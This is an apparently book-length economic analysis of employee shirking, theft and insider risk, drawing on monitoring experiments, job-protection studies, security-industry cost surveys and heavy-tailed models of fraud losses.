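A private employer has a stronger reason to act on absence. If the wholesaler's driver doesn't turn up, her customers complain by noon and she may lose their orders. A health official who excuses a nurse loses nothing, because the nurse's salary comes from the public budget and the clinic doesn't depend on patients' fees. In *Teacher Absence in India*, private school teachers were 8 percentage points less likely to be absent than government teachers in the same village. Government teachers' job security probably adds to the difference, although Seva Mandir's teachers had no such security and it dismissed none of them during the camera experiment.

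Patients and parents have reason to complain but little power over the staff. Villagers in Udaipur could press health officials only through their representative in the state assembly, who answered to many villages with many other demands. Most villagers had also given up on public care. Households averaged about one visit every two months to any kind of healer or health worker, and less than a quarter of those visits were to a public facility.

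The harm from a nurse's absence is hard to estimate. Even when a post was open, observers found fewer than one patient there on average, and nurses' better attendance in the scheme's first months didn't bring in more. A nurse's absence on a particular day may therefore have deprived few people of care. But years of unpredictable closures could plausibly have driven patients away, and poor people used public facilities less where the posts were closed more often. Nurses could also have stayed home because nobody came.

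The poorest third of households relied especially on traditional healers. A visit to a healer cost Rs 131 on average, compared with Rs 33 at a government health post. When a nurse doesn't come to work, taxpayers still pay the nurse's salary, and a patient who goes to a healer instead pays about four times as much for treatment by someone with no medical training.

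## Do employees shirk more when monitoring or dismissal is less likely?

The nurses in Udaipur came to work more often when they could lose pay for being absent, and attendance fell back once their supervisors began excusing absences. A change like this is better evidence of self-interest than a survey or a single absence rate, because the nurses' health and bus connections presumably stayed much the same while the risk of losing pay rose and then fell.

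Suppose the wholesaler's storemen miss 8% of their working days when nobody checks on them, and 5% once she starts phoning the warehouse at eight every morning. The calls don't reduce illness, so unless some of the men now come in ill, at least 3 percentage points of the absence were a choice. That figure is a minimum because the other 5% may be illness, or it may include some skipping that the calls don't deter.

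This reasoning needs a comparison group, because absence might have fallen anyway when the winter ended. It also needs a way of measuring misconduct that doesn't change when oversight does. If a firm doubles its checks, it may catch 20% of thefts instead of 10%. Actual thefts could then fall from 100 to 80 while recorded thefts rise from 10 to 16, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the checks had increased theft.

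### False pledges at a call center

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, solved the measurement problem by working with a company that raised donations by telephone. Its callers had a financial incentive to report false pledges. The company checked by calling back some of the supposed donors, and callers could expect to be told about any pledge it found to be false.

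For the experiment, the company kept making callbacks but secretly varied the share of detected false pledges that it reported back to the call centers. Callers at a site that received few reports would conclude that they were unlikely to be caught, while the company still knew how many pledges were false.

Nagin and colleagues tested what they call the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the callers made up more pledges when detection seemed less likely, as the model predicts. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all. How callers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated its staff in general.

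A caller who doesn't cheat more when monitoring weakens isn't necessarily honest. Imagine 100 callers, of whom 60 never invent a pledge, 10 invent pledges whatever the risk, and 30 invent them only when they think they will get away with it. Weaker monitoring changes the behavior of only the 30. The experiment identifies people like these, whose cheating clearly depends on the odds of being caught, but callers whose rate of false pledges doesn't change are honest only if that rate is zero.

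The way a company pays workers can also change how much they cheat, even if monitoring stays the same. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List studied more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers under different pay contracts. Paying workers based on their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. A company that pays this way will record more misconduct than one that pays a fixed wage, even if it hires the same people.

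### Theft-detection software in restaurants

The callers' false reports cost their employer money indirectly, but restaurant servers can take cash directly. In a well-known method called the wagon wheel, a customer pays cash for a soda, and the server uses the ordering system to move that soda to the bill of a new customer who has just ordered one. The restaurant has sold two sodas but recorded only one, and the server keeps the first customer's cash. A server can also take the cash and then cancel the sale as a mistake, or record the meal as free.

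In a 2013 draft of *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied Restaurant Guard, software that looks for these patterns and sends managers a weekly report naming the servers involved. Their data cover 392 restaurants from five chains in 38 American states, between March 2010 and February 2012. About 22,000 of the employees were servers or bartenders.

The vendor also ran its detection program on sales records from before each restaurant had the software, so the researchers could see earlier suspicious transactions that the managers never saw. Theft was therefore measured the same way before and after installation, and only the managers' knowledge changed. Restaurants got the software at different times, depending on when the vendor's installation team could reach them rather than on how much theft they had.

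The researchers could therefore compare changes across restaurants. Suppose flagged theft falls from $110 a week to $90 at a restaurant that has just installed the software, while it rises from $110 to $114 at one that has not yet installed it. The estimated effect is a fall of $24, which is the $20 drop plus the $4 rise expected without the software.

| Per restaurant | Weekly average | Estimated effect of the software |
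|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft | $108 | Down about $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | $43,697 | Up $2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales | $8,879 | Up $927 (10.5%) |
| Tips, as a share of the bill | 14.8% | Up 0.3 percentage points |

Weekly theft was down $7 in the first month after installation and $48 in the third, so the effect wasn't just a brief reaction to novelty, though some restaurants had no third month in the data. The researchers also repeated the analysis 60 times with random installation dates in place of the real ones, and at most one or two of those runs showed a significant effect on any outcome.

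Firing thieves explains little of the improvement. Theft fell by five to six cents per hour worked, and the estimate was nearly the same when the researchers compared the same servers before and after the software was introduced. Many managers were reluctant to dismiss anyone, because training a replacement is expensive and they would have had to replace a large part of their staff. More often, they let staff know about the software. Servers with past flagged thefts became more likely to leave, but not especially in the two weeks after a flagged theft, which suggests that they quit rather than were fired.

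The software flags only thefts that a server couldn't plausibly deny, so servers actually took much more than the $108 a week, or 0.25% of revenue, that it detected. The 22% drop could be too high if some servers switched to tricks that the software doesn't detect. For example, Pierce and colleagues couldn't observe whether servers who stopped pocketing cash began taking food home.

Revenue rose by more than 100 times as much as flagged theft fell. If the whole $2,975 increase were money that servers had previously stolen, the software would have been flagging less than 4% of theft. The draft favors the explanation that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. By the time the article was published as *Cleaning House* (2015), the researchers were weighing four explanations. Joe's *Week 11*, a summary for a university course, reports that their results cast significant doubt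 on the tips explanation. The explanation most consistent with the evidence was that servers believed managers were now watching their work in general.

The estimated revenue gain of $2,975 a week per restaurant is also much larger than the hourly figures imply. By the draft's estimate, existing servers sold about $2 more per hour once the software was in place. With 15.5 servers per restaurant working about 22 hours a week, that adds up to roughly $690, less than a quarter of the gain. The same calculation for theft gives a fall of $17 to $20 a week, reasonably close to the estimated $24. Much of the extra revenue may come from longer hours rather than better behavior, since servers with no flagged thefts worked more than two extra hours a week after the change. So the fall in theft is better established than the rise in revenue.

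The software recorded no theft in 86.7% of the weeks that individual servers worked. The chance of any flagged theft in a given week fell by only one or two points from 13.3% after restaurants adopted the software. Before then, 4,034 servers had at least one flagged theft. They were 18% of all the servers and bartenders in the data, and a larger share of those who worked before adoption. The true share of thieves must be higher, because the software misses so much. More than three-quarters of the flagged theft continued after managers could see it, so many of the people who stole weren't deterred by a report that rarely led to dismissal.

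### Tracked minibuses in Nairobi

In Kenya, a minibus driver usually agrees to pay the owner a daily sum and keeps any fares above it. The owner pays for repairs. If the driver takes a rutted track to avoid a traffic jam, he might fit in another trip worth $6 to him but do $10 of damage to the suspension, leaving the two of them $4 worse off overall. The owner can't easily object, because she doesn't know where the bus went.

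Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, fitted tracking devices to 255 minibuses whose owners each managed only one. They gave a random half of the owners an app showing where the bus had been, how long and how far it had driven, and any safety violations. All the drivers knew about the device, so the groups differed only in whether the owner could see the data.

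UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) summarizes the published results of the six-month experiment. Among owners with access, repair costs fell by roughly 45% and profits were almost 14% higher by the fourth month. Drivers spent about 10% more hours on the road to bring in about the same revenue as before.

Part of the improvement came from a change in the contract. Owners who could see the data lowered the daily sum by about 5%, which reduced the pressure to take risks. In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) describe the owners as changing the terms to get more effort and less risk. The 45% therefore reflects both the owners' better information and the changed contract, so it shouldn't all be credited to fear of being caught.

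The drivers became more careful with the buses, but they did not clearly drive more safely. In a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the study, the researchers reported that unsafe driving events were as frequent as before. Those events had little to do with the off-route driving that damaged the vehicles. Owners seem to have used the data mainly to stop the behavior that cost them money.

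At the end of the study, 98% of drivers said they preferred driving with the device, mostly because owners trusted them more. A driver who has done a good day's work but collected little can now prove that he was on the road. But the 2021 paper estimates that monitoring made the job worth about $31 less to the driver, or 7% of its value to him, while the owner gained about $41. By that estimate, most of the owner's gain came at the driver's expense, and the two together gained only about $10. The estimate includes the longer hours and the lost freedom to take risks, but probably not the value of being trusted.

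### Absence after probation

An employer can also lose leverage over employees when it can no longer dismiss them. New white-collar employees at a large Italian bank had no protection against dismissal during their first twelve weeks and strong protection after that. In *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2001) tracked the weekly attendance of 858 of these employees, hired between January 1993 and February 1995, for a year each.

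Days of absence per week more than doubled once employees were protected from dismissal. In the published version, Riphahn and Ichino (2005) report that the increase was clearest among men, who made up 545 of the 858 employees.

Absence at the bank jumped when the twelve weeks ended, which counts against some other explanations. If new employees gradually learned that colleagues take a day off now and then, or worked hard at the start to earn a promotion and then relaxed, absence would rise smoothly over the months. The comparison also follows the same people through both periods, so it doesn't depend on who chose to work there.

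Employees might still have put off minor operations and dental appointments until their jobs were safe, which would lower absence before the twelfth week and raise it afterward. But the postponed absence would be spread over the remaining 40 weeks of the year. For absence to double on average over those weeks, employees would have had to postpone more than 40% of the absence they would normally have had during probation. This is possible, but it seems like more than minor operations and dental appointments could account for.

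Even if absence doubles, the loss may be small. If absence rises from two days a year to four, the employer loses an extra 0.8% of a 250-day working year. New employees on trial are also probably on unusually good behavior, so the bank couldn't expect the same attendance from everyone if it abolished job protection.

Two studies of established workplaces found smaller effects. In 2004, Chicago's public schools made it much easier for principals to dismiss teachers who did not yet have tenure. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, compared these teachers with tenured colleagues whose protection hadn't changed, and found that the policy reduced absence by about 10%. Some of this fall may have come from principals dismissing teachers who were often absent, rather than from teachers changing their habits.

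*Employment Protection and Sickness Absence* (Olsson, 2009) studies a Swedish rule that requires firms to lay off their newest employees first. From 2001, firms with up to ten employees could exempt two people from the rule, so long-serving employees could no longer be sure that newer, more diligent colleagues would be laid off before them. Sickness absence at these small firms fell by more than 13% compared with larger ones, and short absences fell the most. Olsson attributes the overall fall to changed behavior rather than to a change in who worked there.

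The effects in Chicago and Sweden are probably smaller because the changes were smaller. A bank employee went from no protection to nearly complete protection overnight, while a Swedish employee faced a somewhat higher risk of losing his job if his firm ever had to make cuts. *Absenteeism and Employment Protection* reports that all three of its case studies, including the bank, support a link between job security and absence.

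### Coming to work ill

The results of all these absence studies could also arise without any shirking. Suppose 4 of every 100 bank employees are too ill to work in a typical week. During probation, two of them stay home and the other two come in anyway because they are afraid of losing their jobs. Once probation ends after the twelfth week, all four stay home. Recorded absence doubles, even though everyone who stays home is too ill to work.

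The jump in the twelfth week doesn't rule this out. It shows that employees made a choice, but they could have been deciding whether to skip work while well or whether to stay home while ill. The Swedish finding about short absences doesn't settle the question either. A person with a broken leg will be away whatever the rules are, but a cold lasts a day or two whether it is real or faked.

Some of the extra absence is very likely real illness, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to hide an illness and come to work. The increase after probation is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much job protection added to shirking at the bank. An employer who removed the protection would also gain less than the attendance figures suggest, because sick employees work slowly and infect their colleagues.

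This objection doesn't affect the evidence on monitoring, because feeling secure enough to look after their health doesn't explain why callers invent donations or servers pocket cash. The call center and the restaurants are therefore stronger evidence than the bank that some employees take advantage when the risk is low.

### When control reduces effort

Monitoring can also make people less willing to do more than they have to. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up for another player, the principal, who got double that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to require a minimum.

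When the principal could impose a minimum contribution of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23.0 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. Purely selfish agents would have given nothing when free and exactly 10 under the minimum, so a principal facing only such agents should always impose it. The minimum did make the most selfish agents give more, but many of the others gave less, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. When the available minimum was 20 points, the averages were almost the same, at 26.7 without it and 25.4 with it, because the higher minimum forced more out of the selfish agents.

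The game shows that control can have a downside of this kind, but it is a poor guide to how large that downside is at work. The agents were choosing how generous to be, and no rule required them to give more than the minimum. A server who pockets cash is breaking a rule that most people accept, and so may find it harder to resent a manager for checking. The Kenyan drivers even thought their relationship with the owners had improved, although Schönholzer told UC Santa Cruz that employees elsewhere might feel less trusted.

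Monitoring looks less effective across a wider range of settings than it does in the restaurants and minibuses. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined results from 94 samples. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average, and found that it increases stress. Attitudes were better where organizations monitored openly and less invasively.

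These results can both be right. Performance covers everything an employee is supposed to do, while the restaurant software checked only for six kinds of theft. An employer has little to gain from counting the keystrokes of an accountant who already works hard, and doing so may annoy her. The bus owners in Nairobi had much more to gain, because their drivers had been damaging the buses and the owners knew almost nothing about it. The owners also changed the contract once they had the data, whereas an employer who only installs a tracker doesn't change people's reasons for misbehaving.

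The call-center experiment suggests that the same control can affect coworkers differently. If a firm has ten employees who cheat when they can and ninety who don't, strict monitoring may reduce both the losses from the ten and the goodwill of the ninety. The average effect across the firm could then be close to zero, even though monitoring affected both groups.

### The same staff under different controls

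A loss rate measured at one workplace therefore depends partly on the controls in force there. Restaurant servers took less money from their employers once managers could see the reports, and most of them were the same people as before. Village teachers were absent half as often when their pay depended on photographs showing they had attended. Even a perfect measurement of theft at an American retailer would only show how much staff take when there are cameras, stock counts and the threat of dismissal, and the same people might take much more without those controls.

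Not all employees shirk more when monitoring is less likely. Many of the callers didn't invent more pledges when the company seemed to stop noticing. In Clark and Hollinger's survey, about two-thirds of employees admitted to none of the listed thefts, although many of them must have had chances to steal off camera. If the wholesaler stopped counting her stock tomorrow, her driver would probably take more fittings home, and one or two of his colleagues might start. Her losses would then depend mainly on how many of her 20 employees are like him, and she can't learn that from her losses while she is still counting the stock.

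## How much do insiders cost in security incidents?

If the wholesaler's driver takes a box of taps, the next stock count will show that it is missing. A sales representative who copies the customer list leaves the original in place, so the wholesaler may learn about the copy only when a rival starts calling its customers. Companies usually discover this kind of loss through a security incident, so most estimates of its cost come from the security industry. One widely quoted study puts the cost of insiders at $19.5 million a year per organization, but malicious insiders account for only about a quarter of that.

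### Who counts as an insider

Estimates of insider incidents usually combine those caused by careless staff, by malicious staff and by people using stolen staff credentials. At the wholesaler's firm, a clerk might email customers' bank details to the wrong address. A sales representative might sell the customer list to a competitor. Or a criminal might trick the bookkeeper into typing her password into a fake website, then log in as her.

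Only the sales representative is clearly putting his own interests ahead of his employer's. The clerk made a mistake, and the bookkeeper is a victim of an outsider.

The groups overlap somewhat in practice. Some careless employees ignore security rules because following them is tedious, which is a mild form of self-interest. Some malicious insiders want revenge and gain nothing, like the storeman who smashed a pallet of basins. The malicious group is still the closest match to self-interested misconduct.

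### The malicious part of $19.5 million

The $19.5 million figure comes from *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, the latest in a series that the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, began in 2016. The firm interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations. It counted an incident if it harmed the organization's core data, networks or systems.

| Group | Incidents per organization per year | Cost per incident | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
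|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless staff | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million | 53% |
| Malicious staff | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million | 24% |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million | 23% |

Ponemon's summary describes the $4.7 million as the average cost of one malicious incident, but Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* correctly gives it as the cost per organization per year:

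6.3 × $742,125 = $4.7 million.

The published incident counts are slightly inconsistent. The averages in the table add up to 25.4 incidents per organization, but the study's total of 7,490 incidents works out to 21.2. Ponemon also reports that 27% of incidents were malicious, while the averages imply 25%. Using 21.2 incidents and 27% would lower the yearly cost of malicious insiders to about $4.2 million, but their share of the total would still be about a quarter.

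Ponemon's $4.7 million includes spending on surveillance, investigation and containment as well as damage. Technology, including software licenses and part of the purchase price of equipment, makes up 30% of the cost across all three groups. If the same share applies to malicious incidents, technology accounts for about $1.4 million. Some of this spending is what Jensen and Meckling would call monitoring rather than residual loss. A company that buys more monitoring software could therefore report a higher cost of insider risk even if its staff behaved no worse.

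### Organizations without an incident

Every organization in Ponemon's study had experienced at least one material insider incident. The $4.7 million is therefore an average for affected organizations, and including organizations without such an incident would lower it.

PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026) surveyed the consultancy's clients, including unaffected organizations, and 33% reported an insider-related incident in the past year. If a third of all organizations had malicious insider costs like those in Ponemon's study and the rest had none, the average would be about $1.5 million. That might still be too high, because PwC's figure can include incidents that aren't material enough for Ponemon to count.

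Another Ponemon survey, sponsored by the security company OPSWAT, found a higher prevalence. According to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*, 61% of organizations had suffered breaches involving files over two years because of careless or malicious insiders. If a third of organizations have an incident each year, and having one doesn't make another more likely, about 55% will have at least one in two years. The two surveys' results are therefore closer than they seem, although the same organizations probably tend to have repeated incidents, which would make the two-year figure lower than 55%.

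### Why the insider share varies

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, attributes a far smaller share to malicious insiders. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorized party definitely received data. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers.

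IBM's annual study of breach costs covers fewer cases in more detail. For the latest edition, IBM (2026) analyzed breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute collected the data, as it did for the insider study.

| | Ponemon's insider study | Verizon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shares describe | Insider incidents | Confirmed breaches | Breaches |
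| Malicious staff | 27% | 3% | Not separated from outside attackers |
| Careless staff | 53% | 8% | 23% (all human error) |
| Stolen credentials | 20% | About 12% | Not separated from other attacks |

Verizon's 3% is for "privilege misuse", in which people abuse access they legitimately have. Its 8% is for errors such as sending data to the wrong person. The 12% for stolen credentials is a rough conversion from Verizon's finding that attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% of the breaches that involved neither error nor misuse. Those breaches were about nine-tenths of the total.

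Most of the gap between Ponemon's 27% and Verizon's 3% arises because Verizon's total includes ordinary hacking and Ponemon's doesn't. The three groups together account for 23% of breaches in Verizon's data. Malicious staff account for 3 of those 23 points, or 13%, which is about half of Ponemon's share.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from which cases reach each study. An administrator who deletes files before quitting has caused an incident but not a breach, because nobody received any data. If a company quietly dismisses an employee for copying files, Verizon's contributors may never hear about it, but the company's security manager could still tell Ponemon.

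The share of breaches involving any insider is higher than 3%. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* puts it at 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. But Verizon's definition of an insider also covers careless employees, such as one who leaves confidential papers in the seat pocket of a plane. Errors and misuse together make up 11% of breaches, so most of the 12% appears to come from carelessness.

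Privilege misuse fell from 8% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean employees became more honest, because the share also falls when other kinds of breaches increase. If 7 of 100 breaches involve misuse one year, and the other 93 double to 186 the next, the share falls to 3.6% even though the number of misuse breaches stays at 7. A change in who contributes data could also lower the share.

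IBM's categories can mislead in the opposite direction. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) found that malicious attacks caused 55% of the breaches IBM studied. That figure includes attacks by outside hackers, so it isn't the share caused by malicious staff.

### What one breach costs

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, breaches by malicious insiders cost an average of $4.92 million, compared with $4.67 million for breaches involving stolen credentials and $3.62 million for those caused by insider error. The average for all breaches was $4.44 million.

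A malicious breach in IBM's study therefore cost more than six times as much as a malicious incident in Ponemon's insider study. One reason is that IBM's breaches were larger. IBM included only those that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, while an incident in Ponemon's study didn't have to expose any. IBM also counted the costs of informing victims, paying fines and losing customers. Lost business alone averaged $1.38 million per breach.

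Customer losses are especially hard to measure because some customers would have left anyway. IBM's figures include an extrapolated value for these losses, and interviewees reported their costs by marking a position on a line rather than giving exact amounts from the accounts. IBM acknowledges that the sample wasn't scientific, that margins of error can't be calculated, and that organizations with mature security programs are probably overrepresented. So it's unclear whether the 11% gap in cost between malicious insider breaches and the average breach reflects a real difference.

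Malicious insiders were the most expensive cause of a breach in that edition, at an average of $4.92 million, just above the $4.91 million for breaches through suppliers. In the 2026 edition, the most expensive cause was fraudulent calls and text messages, at $5.29 million. Abnormal AI's *IBM Reports $6M Cost per AI-Driven Breach as AI Industrializes Human-Centric Attacks* (2026) gives that edition's figure for abuse of valid accounts as $5.07 million. Outsiders with stolen passwords can also abuse valid accounts, so this figure isn't an update of the $4.92 million for malicious insiders.

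### The sponsors' interests

All of these companies sell security products or services. DTEX, which sponsored the Ponemon Institute's 2026 insider study, sells software for managing insider risk. IBM and ObserveIT, which makes software for monitoring employees, sponsored Ponemon's *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020). Verizon's breach report doesn't estimate what insiders cost, but Verizon promotes the report to business customers.

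Ponemon conducts its studies independently, but a sponsor's interest affects which numbers get attention, even though it doesn't make them wrong. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* puts the total for all three groups in its title, although more than half of that cost comes from carelessness.

DTEX also promotes a finding that companies with an insider risk program avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. At the study's average of about $766,000 per incident, avoiding seven would save only $5.4 million, so the other $2.8 million would have to come from reducing the cost of other incidents. The $8.2 million is also more than the $4.7 million that malicious insiders cost in total, so much of a saving that large would have to come from preventing mistakes or stolen credentials. Companies with these programs may also have lower losses for other reasons, such as better-trained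 staff.

### Who does it, and how employers find out

Case files are more informative about malicious insiders than these averages. Researchers at the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University have collected such cases since the early 2000s, largely from court records and investigations. Sabotage typically came from technical staff with a grievance, often after a dispute or dismissal. People who stole information were often about to leave for another job and tended to take material they had worked on themselves. Fraud more often involved employees in nontechnical jobs who misused the access their work required.

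Colleagues, customers or auditors, rather than security software, detected many of these cases. That is plausible, since software records the same action whether a sales representative opens the customer list to call a customer or to sell the list. In IBM's 2025 study, organizations took an average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider, compared with 162 days for an insider's error.

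Like other records of detected misconduct, these files can't show how common malicious insiders are, and they overrepresent offenses that someone could prove in court.

Verizon's 2026 report analyzes the risk from North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. A company that hires one has a malicious insider, but such cases are poor evidence of how often ordinary staff turn against their employers.

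### The cost as a share of revenue

Ponemon's results by size allow a rough comparison with other losses. Organizations with more than 75,000 employees spent an average of $28.4 million a year on insider incidents, and those with fewer than 500 spent $8.9 million. Suppose each employee brings in $250,000 of revenue, as at the wholesaler's firm, and malicious staff account for 24% of the cost at organizations of every size.

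| Employees | Revenue | Cost of all insider incidents | Cost of malicious insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 75,000 | More than $18.75 billion | Less than 0.15% of revenue | Less than 0.04% |
| Fewer than 500 | Less than $125 million | More than 7% of revenue | More than 1.7% |

The figure for small organizations can't be typical. At more than 7% of revenue, insider incidents alone would cost them more than the 5% that ACFE's members attribute to fraud. For the wholesaler, who has 20 employees, that figure would exceed her entire revenue. The small organizations in the study probably had unusually valuable data or unusually bad years, and a few very expensive cases can greatly raise an average.

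The figure for large organizations is more believable. Even if they noticed only a tenth of the damage from malicious insiders, the full cost would be less than 0.4% of revenue, which is below the rough range of 0.5% to 2% for insider fraud. The two costs partly overlap, because a clerk who changes a supplier's bank details in the payment system both commits fraud and causes a security incident.

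This estimate is still a poor guide to the worst cases because IBM excludes very large breaches from its average. If an employee sold ten million customer records, for example, the average would not include that breach.

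## Why does the average loss mislead?

IBM leaves very large breaches out of its average, which makes the average more stable but may exclude most of the money lost. Employee fraud poses the same problem because its losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The average is therefore far above the typical loss, and a single case can change it a lot.

### The largest cases in ACFE's files

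The median fraud in ACFE's 2026 study cost $104,000. A quarter of the frauds cost less than $22,000, and a quarter cost more than $600,000. The average was $1,457,000, 14 times the median, because 20% of the frauds cost more than $1 million.

Even that average leaves out much of the cost of the worst frauds. Before calculating it, ACFE lowered every loss in the top 2.5% of cases to the value at the 97.5th percentile, partly so that nobody could identify those cases. If that value was $15 million, for example, a $500 million fraud counted as $15 million. ACFE also raised the bottom 2.5% of losses, but those are so small that raising them barely changed the average. The true average must be higher than $1,457,000, and the study's total of $3.4 billion is too low for the same reason.

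Fitting a curve to the quartiles gives a rough idea of how much money the cap leaves out. A common choice for losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, a loss of at least ten times the median is as common as a loss of at most a tenth of the median.

The quartiles of any bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is

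σ = ln(600,000 / 22,000) / 1.349 = 3.306 / 1.349 = 2.45.

The average of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here that gives

$104,000 × e^3.00 = $104,000 × 20.1 = $2.1 million.

The average is so far above the median because large losses raise it more than small losses lower it. A fraud that costs ten times the median is $936,000 above it, while one that costs a tenth of the median is only $93,600 below it.

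On this curve, the largest 1% of cases account for 55% of all losses. These cases begin 2.326 standard deviations above the median, and their share of losses equals the part of a standard bell curve that lies below σ − 2.326 = 0.124. The same method gives the other shares.

| Cases | Smallest loss in the group | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | $31 million | 55% |
| Largest 5% | $5.9 million | 79% |
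| Largest 10% | $2.4 million | 88% |

The smaller half of the cases accounts for less than 1% of the money.

The real losses seem to be even more extreme than the curve predicts. The curve puts 18% of frauds above $1 million, slightly below the 20% that ACFE found. Applying ACFE's cap to the curve lowers its average from $2.1 million to about $970,000, but ACFE's capped average is 50% higher than the curve's capped average.

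The fit is still rough, since using only the median and the lower quartile gives an average of $1.5 million, while using only the median and the upper quartile gives $3.0 million. ACFE also counts a misstatement in the accounts as a loss, and its cases aren't a random sample, because each examiner described only the largest one they had investigated. Including the small thefts they left out would lower the average but add little to the total, so the top 1% of cases would probably account for an even larger share of the money.

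### When the average has no limit

A lognormal distribution always has a finite average, but some loss data fit a power law better, and a power law can have an infinite one. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $10,000, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = (10,000 / x)^α.

The tail index, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, one loss in 10 exceeds $100,000 and one in 100 exceeds $1 million. The table shows how much each range of losses adds to the average.

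| Size of loss | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $18,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | $1,800 | $23,000 | $52,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $180 | $23,000 | $115,000 |

A Pareto distribution has an infinite average whenever α is 1 or less. When α is 2, each higher range of losses adds much less to the average than the one before, and the average comes to $20,000. When α is 1, each higher range adds another $23,000, so the total grows without limit. When α is 0.65, each range adds more than the one before.

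Some estimates for fraud are that low. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk.

Estimates of α can depend heavily on a few cases. The Hill method, which Chen and Wang describe as standard, uses only the largest losses. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest loss in that group, then divides 1 by the result. For losses of $100 million, $30 million, $12 million, $8 million and $5 million, the estimate of α is 0.82, which implies an infinite average. Removing the $100 million loss raises the estimate to 1.27, which implies a finite average. Researchers use many more than five losses, which makes the estimate steadier, but the largest losses still affect it most.

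The debate over whether to take such estimates literally has centered on banks' operational risk, which covers much more than employee misconduct. It includes any loss from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli (2004) estimated α at between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of bank business. Six of the estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

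*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what such heavy tails mean for banks that estimate their risk from past losses. One consequence is what the paper calls the "one loss causes ruin" problem, in which a single loss could use up all the capital a bank must hold, or exceed the bank's entire value.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, replied that the average can't be infinite, since no bank can lose more than it is worth. For a bank worth $10 billion, a loss of $15 billion is no worse than one of $10 billion. Losses can still be large within that limit, and fraudulent trading cost Société Générale $6 billion and Daiwa $1.4 billion. Cirillo and Taleb propose estimating the tail as if it had no limit, then converting the result back to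 losses below the bank's value.

Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. The average of any set of recorded losses is finite, yet it may keep rising as more losses come in. They also warn that imposing a limit can produce varying or even misleading results.

An average loss can be finite and still be hard to estimate from past losses. Suppose one bank is worth $1 billion and another is worth $10 billion, and neither can lose more than it is worth. If both have losses with a minimum of $10,000 and α = 0.65, the average loss is about $1.6 million at the first bank and $3.6 million at the second. Both averages are finite, as Cirillo and Taleb say they must be. But the two banks could have identical records so far, because the difference between their averages comes entirely from losses above $1 billion,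 which the larger bank may never have had.

Sharing such losses may not help either. Suppose ten firms agree to split all their fraud losses equally. Each firm then has to pay more than $10 million if any of the ten loses more than $100 million. With α = 0.65, a loss above $100 million is 22% as likely as one above $10 million, but any of the ten firms could have one. Each firm is therefore more than twice as likely to pay more than $10 million as it would be on its own. With α = 2, sharing would make such a payment much less likely. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that decision makers who want to minimize this kind of risk prefer not to spread it. A limit on losses can restore the benefit of sharing, but only if it is low enough to rule out the extreme cases.

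### One answer in a survey

In a survey, a false answer can have the same effect as an extreme loss. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

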